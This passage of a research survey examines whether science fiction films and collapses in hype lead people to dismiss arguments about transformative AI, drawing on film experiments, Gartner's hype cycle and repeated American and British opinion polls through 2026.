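Bingaman and colleagues measured only support, and only immediately after people had looked at the pictures once. Someone who thought the warning was ridiculous could have given the same answers as someone who considered it carefully and rejected it. The researchers also suggested that some people may not have recognised the pictures or known what opinion they implied.

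### A whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview a man with a time machine, has no robots. The researchers excluded students who had already seen or heard of either film, or who missed the second questionnaire, which left 56 participants.

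Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* felt they had a clearer idea of what care robots do, by a full point on a scale from 1 to 5. They were not significantly more willing to use one. The estimated difference was 0.16 of a point, with a margin of error from about −0.3 to +0.65. Both results had barely changed two weeks later.

Appel and colleagues emphasised an indirect effect. The film made the idea of care robots clearer, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their own lives better, and those who felt this were more willing to use them. But the experiment randomised only which film each student saw, so the later steps are correlations, which could exist because students who already liked robots answered every question favourably. Even on the researchers' own account, clarity might also put some people off, which could explain why overall willingness did not change.

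The questionnaire measured how clear an idea the students thought they had, not whether it was correct. The result is therefore compatible with Eden's complaint, because a film could make people confident in a false picture of superintelligence just as *Robot and Frank* made students confident about care robots. The film was also gentle, its robot was helpful, and most of the students were women in their early twenties. With about 28 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect on willingness only if the effect was large.

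### Films as shorthand in conversation

Interviews can show how people use films when they think about the future, though they are poor at measuring effects. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) drew on interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. Half took part in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. The interviewers first asked students to imagine very good and very bad futures with AI, however improbable, and separately asked what they really expected.

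Fifty of the 60 interviewees mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. About a third used a title as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. Asked to describe a terrible future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Of the eight who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven had brought it up themselves.

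This is much higher than the 11% in the American survey, partly because of the method. The Americans gave one brief answer about AI in general, while the Hungarian students talked for 30 to 60 minutes and had to describe a disaster, which easily brings films to mind.

Students who mentioned a film did not necessarily believe its plot. Most thought that films exaggerate, and several explained that a story needs conflict to attract an audience. But only six considered science fiction completely unrealistic, and two considered it highly realistic. Students usually thought the films contained some truth but were, as one put it, "terribly amplified". They set aside the war against the robots but kept a milder worry, for example that people would become dependent on machines or lose control of them. A few reacted against the gloom of the films and became more positive about AI.

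These students mostly separated the worry from the plot, though perhaps not always correctly, whereas the trivialisation claim predicts that someone who dismisses an idea because it resembles *Terminator* will reject both. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away, which removes any reason to act now. Films may have encouraged this by setting such events in a distant future, but the students could also have been judging from the AI of the time. After ChatGPT appeared, they relied less on films and more on their own experience, and some said that its rapid progress had made the films seem more realistic.

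The students also found it much harder to imagine a good future than a bad one. Their utopias consisted mainly of conveniences, such as robots that cook and wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter attribute this difficulty to a shortage of stories about good futures. If they are right, films affect which futures people can describe in detail even when they don't affect which ones people expect.

Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. This is essentially Eden's claim, but they inferred it from their interviews and did not test it. The students discussed futures they had made up, and nobody gave them a serious argument to accept or reject. They were also young, educated and from a single city, so the proportions may not apply to other people.

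### Warnings of extinction and present harms

Some critics think people take stories about AI catastrophe too seriously and neglect the harm AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought popular stories distracted the public from what the technology can currently do. The interviews recorded experts' beliefs about the public, so they are not evidence of how the public reacts.

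*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether such a distraction occurs. They involved 10,800 people in total, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants in three groups saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI's threats to humanity's existence, another's were about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

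In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They realised that this question combined different judgements, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. In the third they used all three measures.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. This result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Respondents thought present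 harms were more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction.

The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence, because the results were mixed and came from a single sitting. A years-long campaign might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments concern individuals, and that talk of existential risk could still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Testing this would require other evidence. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* questions a common version of the charge, that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. It argues that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

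The experiments are relevant to the trivialisation claim because readers who saw headlines about extinction became, on average, more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, rather than dismissing the idea. But the headlines resembled those of a serious newspaper, and the experiments did not compare them with versions that mentioned *Terminator*.

Longer texts can also change opinions quickly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned Americans before and after they read several pages about AI. Some read neutral explanations that described AI in human terms, saying that a model "thinks" and "makes decisions", and others read the same explanations without such language. Another 97 people read published articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. The researchers analysed only the answers of the 815 people who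 passed a reading test.

Human-like language made little or no difference, but readers of the articles about danger took a worse view of AI's effect on society and became less confident that tests could make AI safe. The change in their view of AI's effect on society was about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had really shifted than if they had not. Results were inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to Good's argument. The study compared the same readers before and after, without a control group, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

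### The missing experiment

These studies cover the four outcomes very unevenly. Researchers have studied support the most, in the surveys on AI and mind uploading, the experiment with film pictures and the research on autonomous weapons. The 2024 survey and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi measured judged likelihood, but only the survey related it to fiction. The evidence on fear comes mostly from people's own comments or from researchers inferring it from opposition. None of the studies measured whether a film reference makes people less willing to take an argument seriously.

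*Beyond Apocalyptic Shorthand and Motivational Tools* argues that political scientists treat the label "science fiction" as a sign of illogical thinking. If so, a reference to *Terminator* could make experts take an argument less seriously even if it has no effect on the public. But Carpenter's *Friday Nerd Blegging* describes people in serious policy debates using science fiction jokes to ease tension between opponents, so a joke about films doesn't necessarily mean that the speaker has stopped thinking.

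An experiment could settle much of this by presenting one argument with and without film references. The text might be a 300-word explanation of Good's intelligence explosion, and chance would decide which of three versions each person read:

- The argument alone, with a photograph of a data centre.
- The same argument and photograph, after an opening sentence about a recent advance in computing.
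- The same argument after an opening sentence about Skynet, with a still from *Terminator* instead of the photograph.

The second version would show whether any effect came from the film or just from a longer introduction. Afterwards, participants could choose to read either a fuller account of the argument or an unrelated article, which would reveal their interest better than asking about it. They would also write down the argument's weakest point. Coders who did not know which version each person had read could then count how many answers addressed a step in the reasoning, such as whether each improvement would be harder than the last, and how many only said that the argument sounded like a film. Separate questions would cover fear, support and likelihood.

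If Eden is right, fewer readers of the *Terminator* version should choose the fuller account, and more should answer with a remark about films. If films attract people to the subject, as Hawking and his colleagues evidently hoped when they opened their article with *Transcendence*, more readers should want to continue. Both could happen if the film attracts readers who then judge the argument less carefully.

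The effect would probably be small, so the experiment would need many people. For a comparison between two groups, a standard formula gives the number needed in each for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

number in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. In the experiment with film pictures, the hopeful text and the warning produced a d of 0.17, for which the formula gives about 543 people in each group, or roughly 1,630 for three versions. Appel and colleagues had about 28 in each group, enough only for a d of about 0.75 or more.

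Eden was mainly concerned about policymakers and academic critics, so they should be tested as well as the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts were given a text to read and asked what they found most implausible about it. Adding a film reference to a random half of the copies would turn such a survey into an experiment on the people whose dismissal matters most.

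No such experiment could recreate a world without *Terminator*. Most participants would already know the story, even if they had never seen the film, and some would think of Skynet while reading the plain version. The experiment would therefore probably underestimate the effect of decades of films. It could still measure the effect of putting a picture of a Terminator beside a serious argument.

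## Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Besides films, the collapse of a boom is the other supposed cause of dismissal. If most technologies recover from such a collapse, as Gartner's hype cycle implies, then it is little evidence against an idea, but if most never recover, it is a real warning. The best-known estimate is that only about a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, though this figure is rough because researchers have not agreed on how to measure expectations.

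### From a magazine graph to 100 charts a year

The idea is slightly older than Gartner's version. According to David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, Howard Fosdick published a graph in *Enterprise Systems Journal* in 1992 that showed publicity for an innovation peaking well before the innovation became useful to a company's computing department. Fosdick wanted to help managers predict which technologies would succeed, and he did not assume that a technology would recover once the publicity faded. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, adapted the graph for a 1995 report, and Gartner came to present the curve as the normal path of a new technology.

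Fosdick admitted that he had not quantified his observation. Fenn similarly described the curve as "really an observation we were seeing with technology" (quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022).

The curve was a commercial success. By 2018 Gartner was publishing around 100 hype cycles a year, covering about 1,900 technologies, according to *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018). The best known is its annual chart of emerging technologies. Gartner (2024) chose the 25 technologies in the 2024 edition from more than 2,000.

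According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, the analysts consult stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries to reach a consensus on where a technology belongs. They still have to weigh these against one another. A technology's position can also depend on the chart. In 2003 Linden and Fenn put speech recognition in call centres on the slope of enlightenment, but speech recognition on desktop computers in the trough.

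Gartner's timetable is also loose, so a technology can be late by one estimate and on time by another. Linden and Fenn gave five to eight years for an ordinary technology. Gartner now describes three to five years as common, while its analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle can last anywhere from 10 to 30 years.

The 2003 guide also listed many exceptions to the curve. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies work but stall because too few people want them, and other technologies become extinct when a competitor overtakes them. These categories are realistic, but they make the curve very hard to refute, since almost any history fits either the curve or one of the exceptions. A useful test therefore has to count how many technologies follow the curve itself.

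### What the height of the curve measures

In 2003 Gartner labelled the vertical axis of the hype cycle "visibility". It now describes the axis as measuring expectations, which can fall as visibility rises. When a driverless car kills someone, for example, the technology becomes more visible but people expect less of it.

Researchers who test the curve need something they can count, and each candidate has a weakness:

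- News volume gives a scathing article the same weight as an admiring one.
- Search volume shows curiosity, and it can fall because people have learned how to use a product and no longer need to look it up.
- Investment can lag behind opinion, because companies sign contracts years before they finish paying for them.
- Opinion is closest to what the word "expectations" means, but following it requires someone to have asked the same question repeatedly since before the boom.

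These measures can move in opposite directions. In June 2024, Gartner reported that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, had passed its peak. Gartner also wrote in the report, quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, that investment in AI had "reached a new high". A researcher who measured expectations by investment would have concluded that they were rising.

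The curve also combines two quantities. Linden and Fenn explained that media hype drives the first part, while better performance and growing adoption drive the second. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) presents a version by the engineers Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer, in which a bell-shaped curve of hype and an S-shaped curve of maturity add up to the hype cycle's familiar shape. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the result depends on timing. Its three technologies receive the same hype, which falls from 60 points to 20 and then to 5, and differ only in their maturity.

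| Technology | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matures late | 60 + 5 = 65 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 5 + 40 = 45 |
| Matures early | 60 + 10 = 70 | 20 + 50 = 70 | 5 + 70 = 75 |
| Never matures | 60 + 0 = 60 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

Only the technology that matures late has a trough followed by a recovery. Someone judging by hype alone in year 5 would see the same fall, from 60 to 20, in all three cases and could not tell which technology had a future. The sum is also artificial, because newspaper articles and technical maturity have no common unit. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* says that researchers have barely worked out how the two curves interact.

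Even a visible recovery may not mean that a technology has matured. *Opinion formation dynamics* models the trough as rapid disillusionment that spreads as people influence one another. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) went further in *Mirage of maturity*, arguing that social dynamics alone can generate the whole pattern, including the recovery. Such a model shows what could happen, but does not establish that this is what happened with any real technology. It is still a reason to check whether a product works rather than take renewed enthusiasm as evidence that it does.

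### Counting the technologies that complete the cycle

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's old hype cycle charts in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), after finding no useful review by anyone else. The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people stopped noticing it, and emergent computing, which disappeared from public view. It also showed speech recognition as nearly mature, although it needed decades more.

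Mullany followed Gartner's charts published since 2000 and found that few technologies had gone through an identifiable hype cycle. He also found that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important new technologies early. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "Not that well". Gerard gives the example of the smartphone, which appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been at the peak.

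Mullany suggested two reasons why the curve seems more accurate than it is. People unconsciously remember their predictions as better than they were, and they remember the technologies that succeeded because they still use them. A weakness of his review is that it tests Gartner's analysts as well as the curve. If the analysts overlooked the smartphone's boom, their charts would wrongly suggest that there was none.

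Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also searched Gartner's records for evidence of the cycle. They found inconsistencies and proposed that researchers study peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve. Their study has the same weakness as Mullany's, because it also depends on what Gartner chose to record.

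The most quoted numbers come from *The Economist*, which traced breakthrough technologies over time for its August 2024 article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that "perhaps a fifth" go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others become widely used without those swings in sentiment. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never recover.

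*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which reportedly passed through all five stages. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of one fifth, though differences in sampling and definitions could account for much of the gap. For example, a study that takes technologies' positions from Gartner's charts tests whether analysts move them along the curve, and analysts may do so partly because they expect the curve to hold.

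Studies of single technologies can look more closely at what happens after a peak. Ruef and Markard (2010), in *What happens after a hype?*, examined stationary fuel cells, which produce heat and electricity for buildings. Press attention and expectations fell sharply after a peak in the early 2000s, but much of the development work continued. This suggests that a fall in coverage does not necessarily mean a technology has failed.

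In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), the sociologist Harro van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. They found that the pattern of hype varied a lot between the three fields. Three cases are too few to show which pattern is most common, but they are evidence against a single standard curve.

Data on scientific papers fit the curve somewhat better. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) offers a theory of why hype curves arise and supports it with data on publications about organic light-emitting diodes, which are now used in many screens. The fit was qualitative, and the diodes were one example out of many tests. Publications also reflect what researchers are working on, which may have little to do with what the public expects. The paper notes that earlier research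 had little success verifying Gartner's curve.

Truong tried to test whether generative AI follows the hype cycle by scoring a large set of tweets for sentiment and emotion and tracking the scores over time. He concluded that it does. But his paper appeared in April 2025, less than two and a half years after ChatGPT was released, when Gartner still placed generative AI on the downward part of its curve. The mood on Twitter may have dipped and recovered by then, but that is different from the years of failed products and slow adoption that the curve describes.

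### Virtual reality on the charts, 1995 to 2018

VR appeared on Gartner's first hype cycle chart in 1995. According to Marketoonist, the chart showed it already heading into the "trough of disillusionment". That placement was accurate, since the VR company Virtuality went bankrupt two years later.

By 2003 Linden and Fenn had classed VR with expert systems among the technologies reduced to niche uses. They regarded this as a normal outcome, though a smaller one than the original hype had promised. In the chart's 20th year, VR was at the bottom of the trough and at least five years from broad acceptance, according to New Electronics' *20 years of the Hype Cycle*. The magazine thought VR illustrated the hype cycle well, but also that it was as far from broad use as it had been two decades earlier. That makes VR an odd example, because the curve predicts that technologies recover after the trough.

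VR was still on the list Gartner (2015) published for the following year's chart. By 2017 it had moved towards the right of the chart, and in 2018 it disappeared. The VR blogger Skarredghost interpreted its absence as good news in *Virtual Reality is reaching a mature state according to Gartner* (2018).

A technology's removal from Gartner's hype cycle chart does not show whether it succeeded. When augmented reality, which adds computer images to a view of the real world, left the chart in 2019, the blog Skarredghost asked Gartner why. A spokesperson said that some technologies leave because they are no longer "emerging", while others leave after three years to make room for new ones (Skarredghost, 2019).

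It is hard to say whether VR has completed the hype cycle. In 2003 it seemed to have shrunk permanently to a niche, and in 2017 it seemed to be making a late recovery. By 2026 Meta was cutting back, and even that recovery was in doubt. Estimates such as *The Economist*'s depend on many such decisions, so slightly different rules could easily turn a fifth into a quarter or a seventh.

### What a collapse implies about the future

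*The Economist*'s two figures allow a rough calculation, provided that they apply to the same group of technologies. Imagine 100 of them. Twenty complete the cycle, and these must be the 40% of crashed technologies that recover. The number that crashed is therefore

20 ÷ 0.4 = 50

Of the 50 technologies that crash, 20 recover and 30 do not. The other 50 never crash, either because people adopt them steadily or because they never attract much interest.

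A technology that has crashed thus has a 40% chance of recovering. That sounds discouraging, but whether the crash is bad news depends on how the other 50 do, and neither figure reveals that. Three possibilities give three different answers:

| Successes among the 50 that never crash | Chance of success before a crash is known | Chance after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 in 100, or 50% | 40% |
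| 20 | 40 in 100, or 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 30 in 100, or 30% | 40% |

If 30 of the other 50 succeed, learning of a crash should lower the estimate a little. If 20 succeed, it should make no difference. If only 10 succeed, a crash is a mildly good sign, perhaps because only technologies with some promise attract enough excitement to crash. Even if all 50 succeed, the estimate would fall only from 70% to 40%. People who dismiss an idea outright because a boom has collapsed go much further than this evidence allows.

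Gerard describes promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain who present every slump as an expected dip on the way to the plateau. He points out that during the trough they lack evidence that their technology will recover. On *The Economist*'s 40% figure, a promoter who promises recovery at that point would be wrong more often than right.

The technologies said to "never rise again" are those that had not recovered by the time of the count. One that crashed in 2022 had only two years to recover before *The Economist* published its estimate. A count in 1980 would have included neural networks, which revived a few years later. The true share of recoveries may therefore be higher than 40%, though nobody can know by how much until slower technologies have had time to recover.

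The reason a particular technology crashed is also a better guide to its prospects than the average recovery rate. VR headsets in the 1990s had coarse pictures, a problem that better screens could fix. But no improvement in components could fix a machine whose design violated a law of physics, however many other technologies had recovered from their troughs.

### Generative AI and agents, 2024 to 2026

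In August 2024 Gartner announced that generative AI was "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations". Its analyst Arun Chandrasekaran said businesses were losing excitement about the underlying models and looking for uses that would make money. A year later, BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI was in Gartner's "Trough of Disillusionment". That placement describes the disappointment of companies that bought AI, but the models kept improving, as OpenAI's programming contest results showed a month later.

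Some technologies have moved backwards. Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, went from the slope of enlightenment back to the trough. This does not contradict Gartner's account, because Linden and Fenn had allowed for technologies that go through the cycle repeatedly, but it does mean that a technology on the slope will not necessarily reach the plateau.

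As excitement about generative AI declined, it shifted to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Gartner (2025) put agents at the peak of the hype cycle and referred to "speculative promises". They were still at the peak in 2026. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports a survey in which 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years.

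That 17% fits poorly with Gartner's description of the curve, in which adoption climbs from under 5% to about 30% along the slope. By that measure, agents would be more than halfway up it. Gartner's analysts had reasons for placing them at the peak, since most deployments were narrow and few companies could rely on fully autonomous agents. But agents are in one phase if judged by expectations and another if judged by adoption, so placing a technology on the curve depends heavily on judgement.

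Gartner's AI chart of October 2026 emphasized control. According to Gartner (2026), companies had become less worried about what generative AI could do and more worried about whether applications were reliable and worth the money. Businesses mainly needed to know whether they could account for what their AI was doing and what it cost. Gartner expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks.

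In September 2026, however, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI would grow by 49.5% that year to $2.7 trillion (Kitson, 2026, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*). The total includes chips, servers and devices, so it does not measure confidence in any one kind of AI. Still, if investment were the measure of expectations, the forecast would be hard to reconcile with Gartner's own chart. According to Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, AI moves through the cycle unusually fast partly because of the amount of investment.

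### Applying the curve to the singularity

Linden and Fenn defined the curve's phases by what happens to products and their buyers, but an intelligence explosion has no buyers and no second-generation version. At most, someone could plot how much attention the forecast receives, which would show the hype but nothing equivalent to a product's maturity.

Gartner's Linden and Fenn argued that most technologies follow the curve because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". Raskino told The Irish Times that it also fits new management ideas. If the pattern comes from how people react to novelty, they might also become excited about a forecast, tire of it and return to it later.

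The history of the word "singularity" is a little like the hype cycle. The word became famous after 2005, was then ridiculed, and returned in 2025. But these few events were chosen in hindsight, and Mullany warned that people see the hype cycle in the past because they remember it selectively. No one has measured expectations of a singularity in a way that would confirm the pattern.

Even if the pattern were real and Linden and Fenn were right that the curve's shape comes from people's reactions, a forecast's position on it would show only how people feel about the forecast. They could be tired of a correct forecast or enthusiastic about a wrong one.

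Forecasts also fail differently from products. Buyers can try a headset and find that it makes them sick. The closest equivalent for a forecast is a missed date, as when 2000 passed without the machine Good had predicted. The undated promises that Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype" may never be tested in this way. Supporters who excuse a missed date as a temporary trough in the hype cycle would be making the same mistake as the blockchain promoters Gerard describes.

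*The Economist*'s figure of six in ten can't be used as the odds against a singularity, because it comes from technologies that people could buy and use. The curve is better suited to products that might lead to a singularity, such as agents, and Gartner has treated the two subjects separately. When it announced in 2024 that generative AI was past its peak, it also described AI systems able to perform any task a human can as "beginning to move slowly from science fiction to reality".

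## Opinion polls on AI repeated over time

Pollsters have asked some of the same questions about AI for years, so their results can show whether public interest and worry grew and then collapsed, as in a hype cycle. In the United States, the share of people who have heard a lot about AI has risen since 2022. Worry that AI could end humanity fell modestly during a boom in AI, by about ten points between early 2023 and late 2024, and had recovered most of that by mid-2025.

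Polls on AI measure at least four things. Attention is how much people have heard about it. Expectation is what they think AI will do, such as destroy jobs or exceed human intelligence, and when. Concern is how much these possibilities trouble them, and priority is how highly they rank AI among political issues. A claim that the public has lost interest in transformative AI could refer to any of these measures, which often change separately.

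### ChatGPT and the extinction statement

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people how much they have heard or read about AI, and whether its growing use in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The figures below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, and *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488. Both include results from earlier years.

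| Date | Heard "a lot" about AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | – | 37% |
| December 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 50% |
| February 2026 | 48% | – |
| June 2026 | – | 52% |

In Pew's December 2022 survey, taken about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, concern about AI was almost the same as a year earlier. By the following summer it had risen 14 points, and it has stayed within two points of that level since. Attention kept rising for two more years. The first change in concern and the last change in attention are less certain, because Pew worded the concern question differently in 2021 and shortened the attention question in 2026.

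In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement, signed by senior figures in the field, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should have as much priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The jump in concern that Pew measured came around the same time, but ChatGPT was also becoming famous then, and Pew's question was about AI in daily life.

A question about extinction itself produced different results. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked another 1,989 people on 20 November, six months after the statement, the figure was 43%. The share who were not concerned at all had risen from 17% to 23%. The statement did not leave Americans more worried, though it may have alarmed them for a few weeks, which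 two surveys so far apart would miss.

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in the first survey. *There has been a 10pt increase…* (2023) reports a sudden rise in the share choosing AI after six years of tracking, and links it to ChatGPT and to headlines about the statement. If sensational headlines made people dismiss the danger, fewer should have chosen it. But respondents could pick only three causes, so some may have chosen AI because they had become less worried about something else, such as a pandemic.

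### How attention can rise while concern falls

The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in mid-2023 to 40% in August 2024. Over roughly the same period, concern about extinction fell by 10 points. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 adults, completed on 3 December 2024, in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

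Chance in the choice of respondents is unlikely to explain the fall. The margin of error was about 0.7 points for the huge survey of April 2023 and about 4 points for a survey the size of the later one. The margin for the difference between them is

√(0.7² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 points

which is less than half of the drop.

One might suppose that people found AI less frightening once they knew more about it. But in the MarketingProfs survey, concern was higher, at 49%, among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. An earlier American poll by YouGov found a similar pattern, with 63% of frequent users of AI tools at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Some invented figures show how attentive people can be more worried while overall concern falls:

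- In 2023, 33% of people follow AI closely. Of these, 60% are concerned, compared with 39% of the rest. Overall concern is 0.33 × 60% + 0.67 × 39%, or about 46%.
- In 2024, 40% follow AI closely. Of these, 49% are concerned, compared with 27% of the rest. Overall concern is 0.40 × 49% + 0.60 × 27%, or about 36%.

In this example, more people are paying attention in the second year, and they are still more worried than the rest, but concern has fallen among everyone. A researcher who tracked only attention or only concern would have missed that the two moved in opposite directions.

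Concern then rose again in YouGov's surveys, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 6-point rise is only just too large to put down to chance. But the surveys Gallup runs with Bentley University show a similar fall and rise. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

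Concern may have declined because the idea of AI ending the human race was no longer new. The AI industry was growing fast throughout, so the decline was not a reaction to a collapse in the industry. Even at the low point, more than a third of Americans were concerned about this risk, so it is hard to say that the public had generally dismissed it.

### What people expect AI to do, and when

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew found that the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In Gallup's surveys, which ask about the next ten years, the share rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. The change was largest among the young. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected job losses rose from 62% to 75% in one year, and the share of that age group who thought AI did more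 harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reported growing concern among the young.

Many people seem to expect AI to do damage mainly outside their own industries. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of American workers who told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% to 31%. The share of all Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

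People could lose jobs to AI even if the change were much smaller than the one Good described. Some pollsters have asked about superhuman AI, which is closer to the subject. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 Americans about how likely AI was to exceed human intelligence, and asked separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50. In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults on the timing and probability of advanced AI. Different organisations ran these surveys, so they do not form a series that could show whether the date people expect has changed.

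In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This suggests that many had expected too little, either because they had dismissed the forecasts or because they had never thought about the matter. In 2026, Gallup found that Americans still rated AI worse than people at every task it had also asked about in 2023, including driving and giving medical advice. Fewer thought so than in 2023, but most of those who changed their minds now considered AI about as good as a person, not better.

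### After the disappointment of GPT-5

GPT-5's poor reception in August 2025 led some commentators to declare the forecasts of superintelligence wrong, but the public did not noticeably follow them. In June 2025, 6% of Americans told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be very positive, and 20% said somewhat positive. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) reported the same figures for January 2026. Pew's measures of attention and concern each rose slightly over the following months.

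People also still thought the worst outcomes were possible. In October 2025, two months after the release, YouGov, polling for Yahoo News, asked 1,770 Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said it was somewhat or very likely, and that 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

Surveys months apart could have missed a brief dip, and many respondents had probably never heard that GPT-5 was a disappointment. Still, the result is some evidence against the argument that failed promises discredit the idea of transformative AI. Mostly specialists and investors wrote about the disappointment, and they may be the only people whose opinions it changed.

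### The resignations of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X and said he feared human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention surged over the next few days and grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

Fortune (2026) compared the audience for Coxon's resignation post with the audiences for earlier ones. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which Fortune called nearly identical, had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's warning when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. One person can account for several views, but the sixteenfold difference between Coxon and Leike is too large for that to matter much. The argument had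 barely changed, so the earlier indifference is poor evidence that people had considered it and found it weak.

It is harder to say how far opinion changed. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) release of 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But when Quinnipiac repeated an older question, 53% said that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. People can become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their views on AI in their daily lives.

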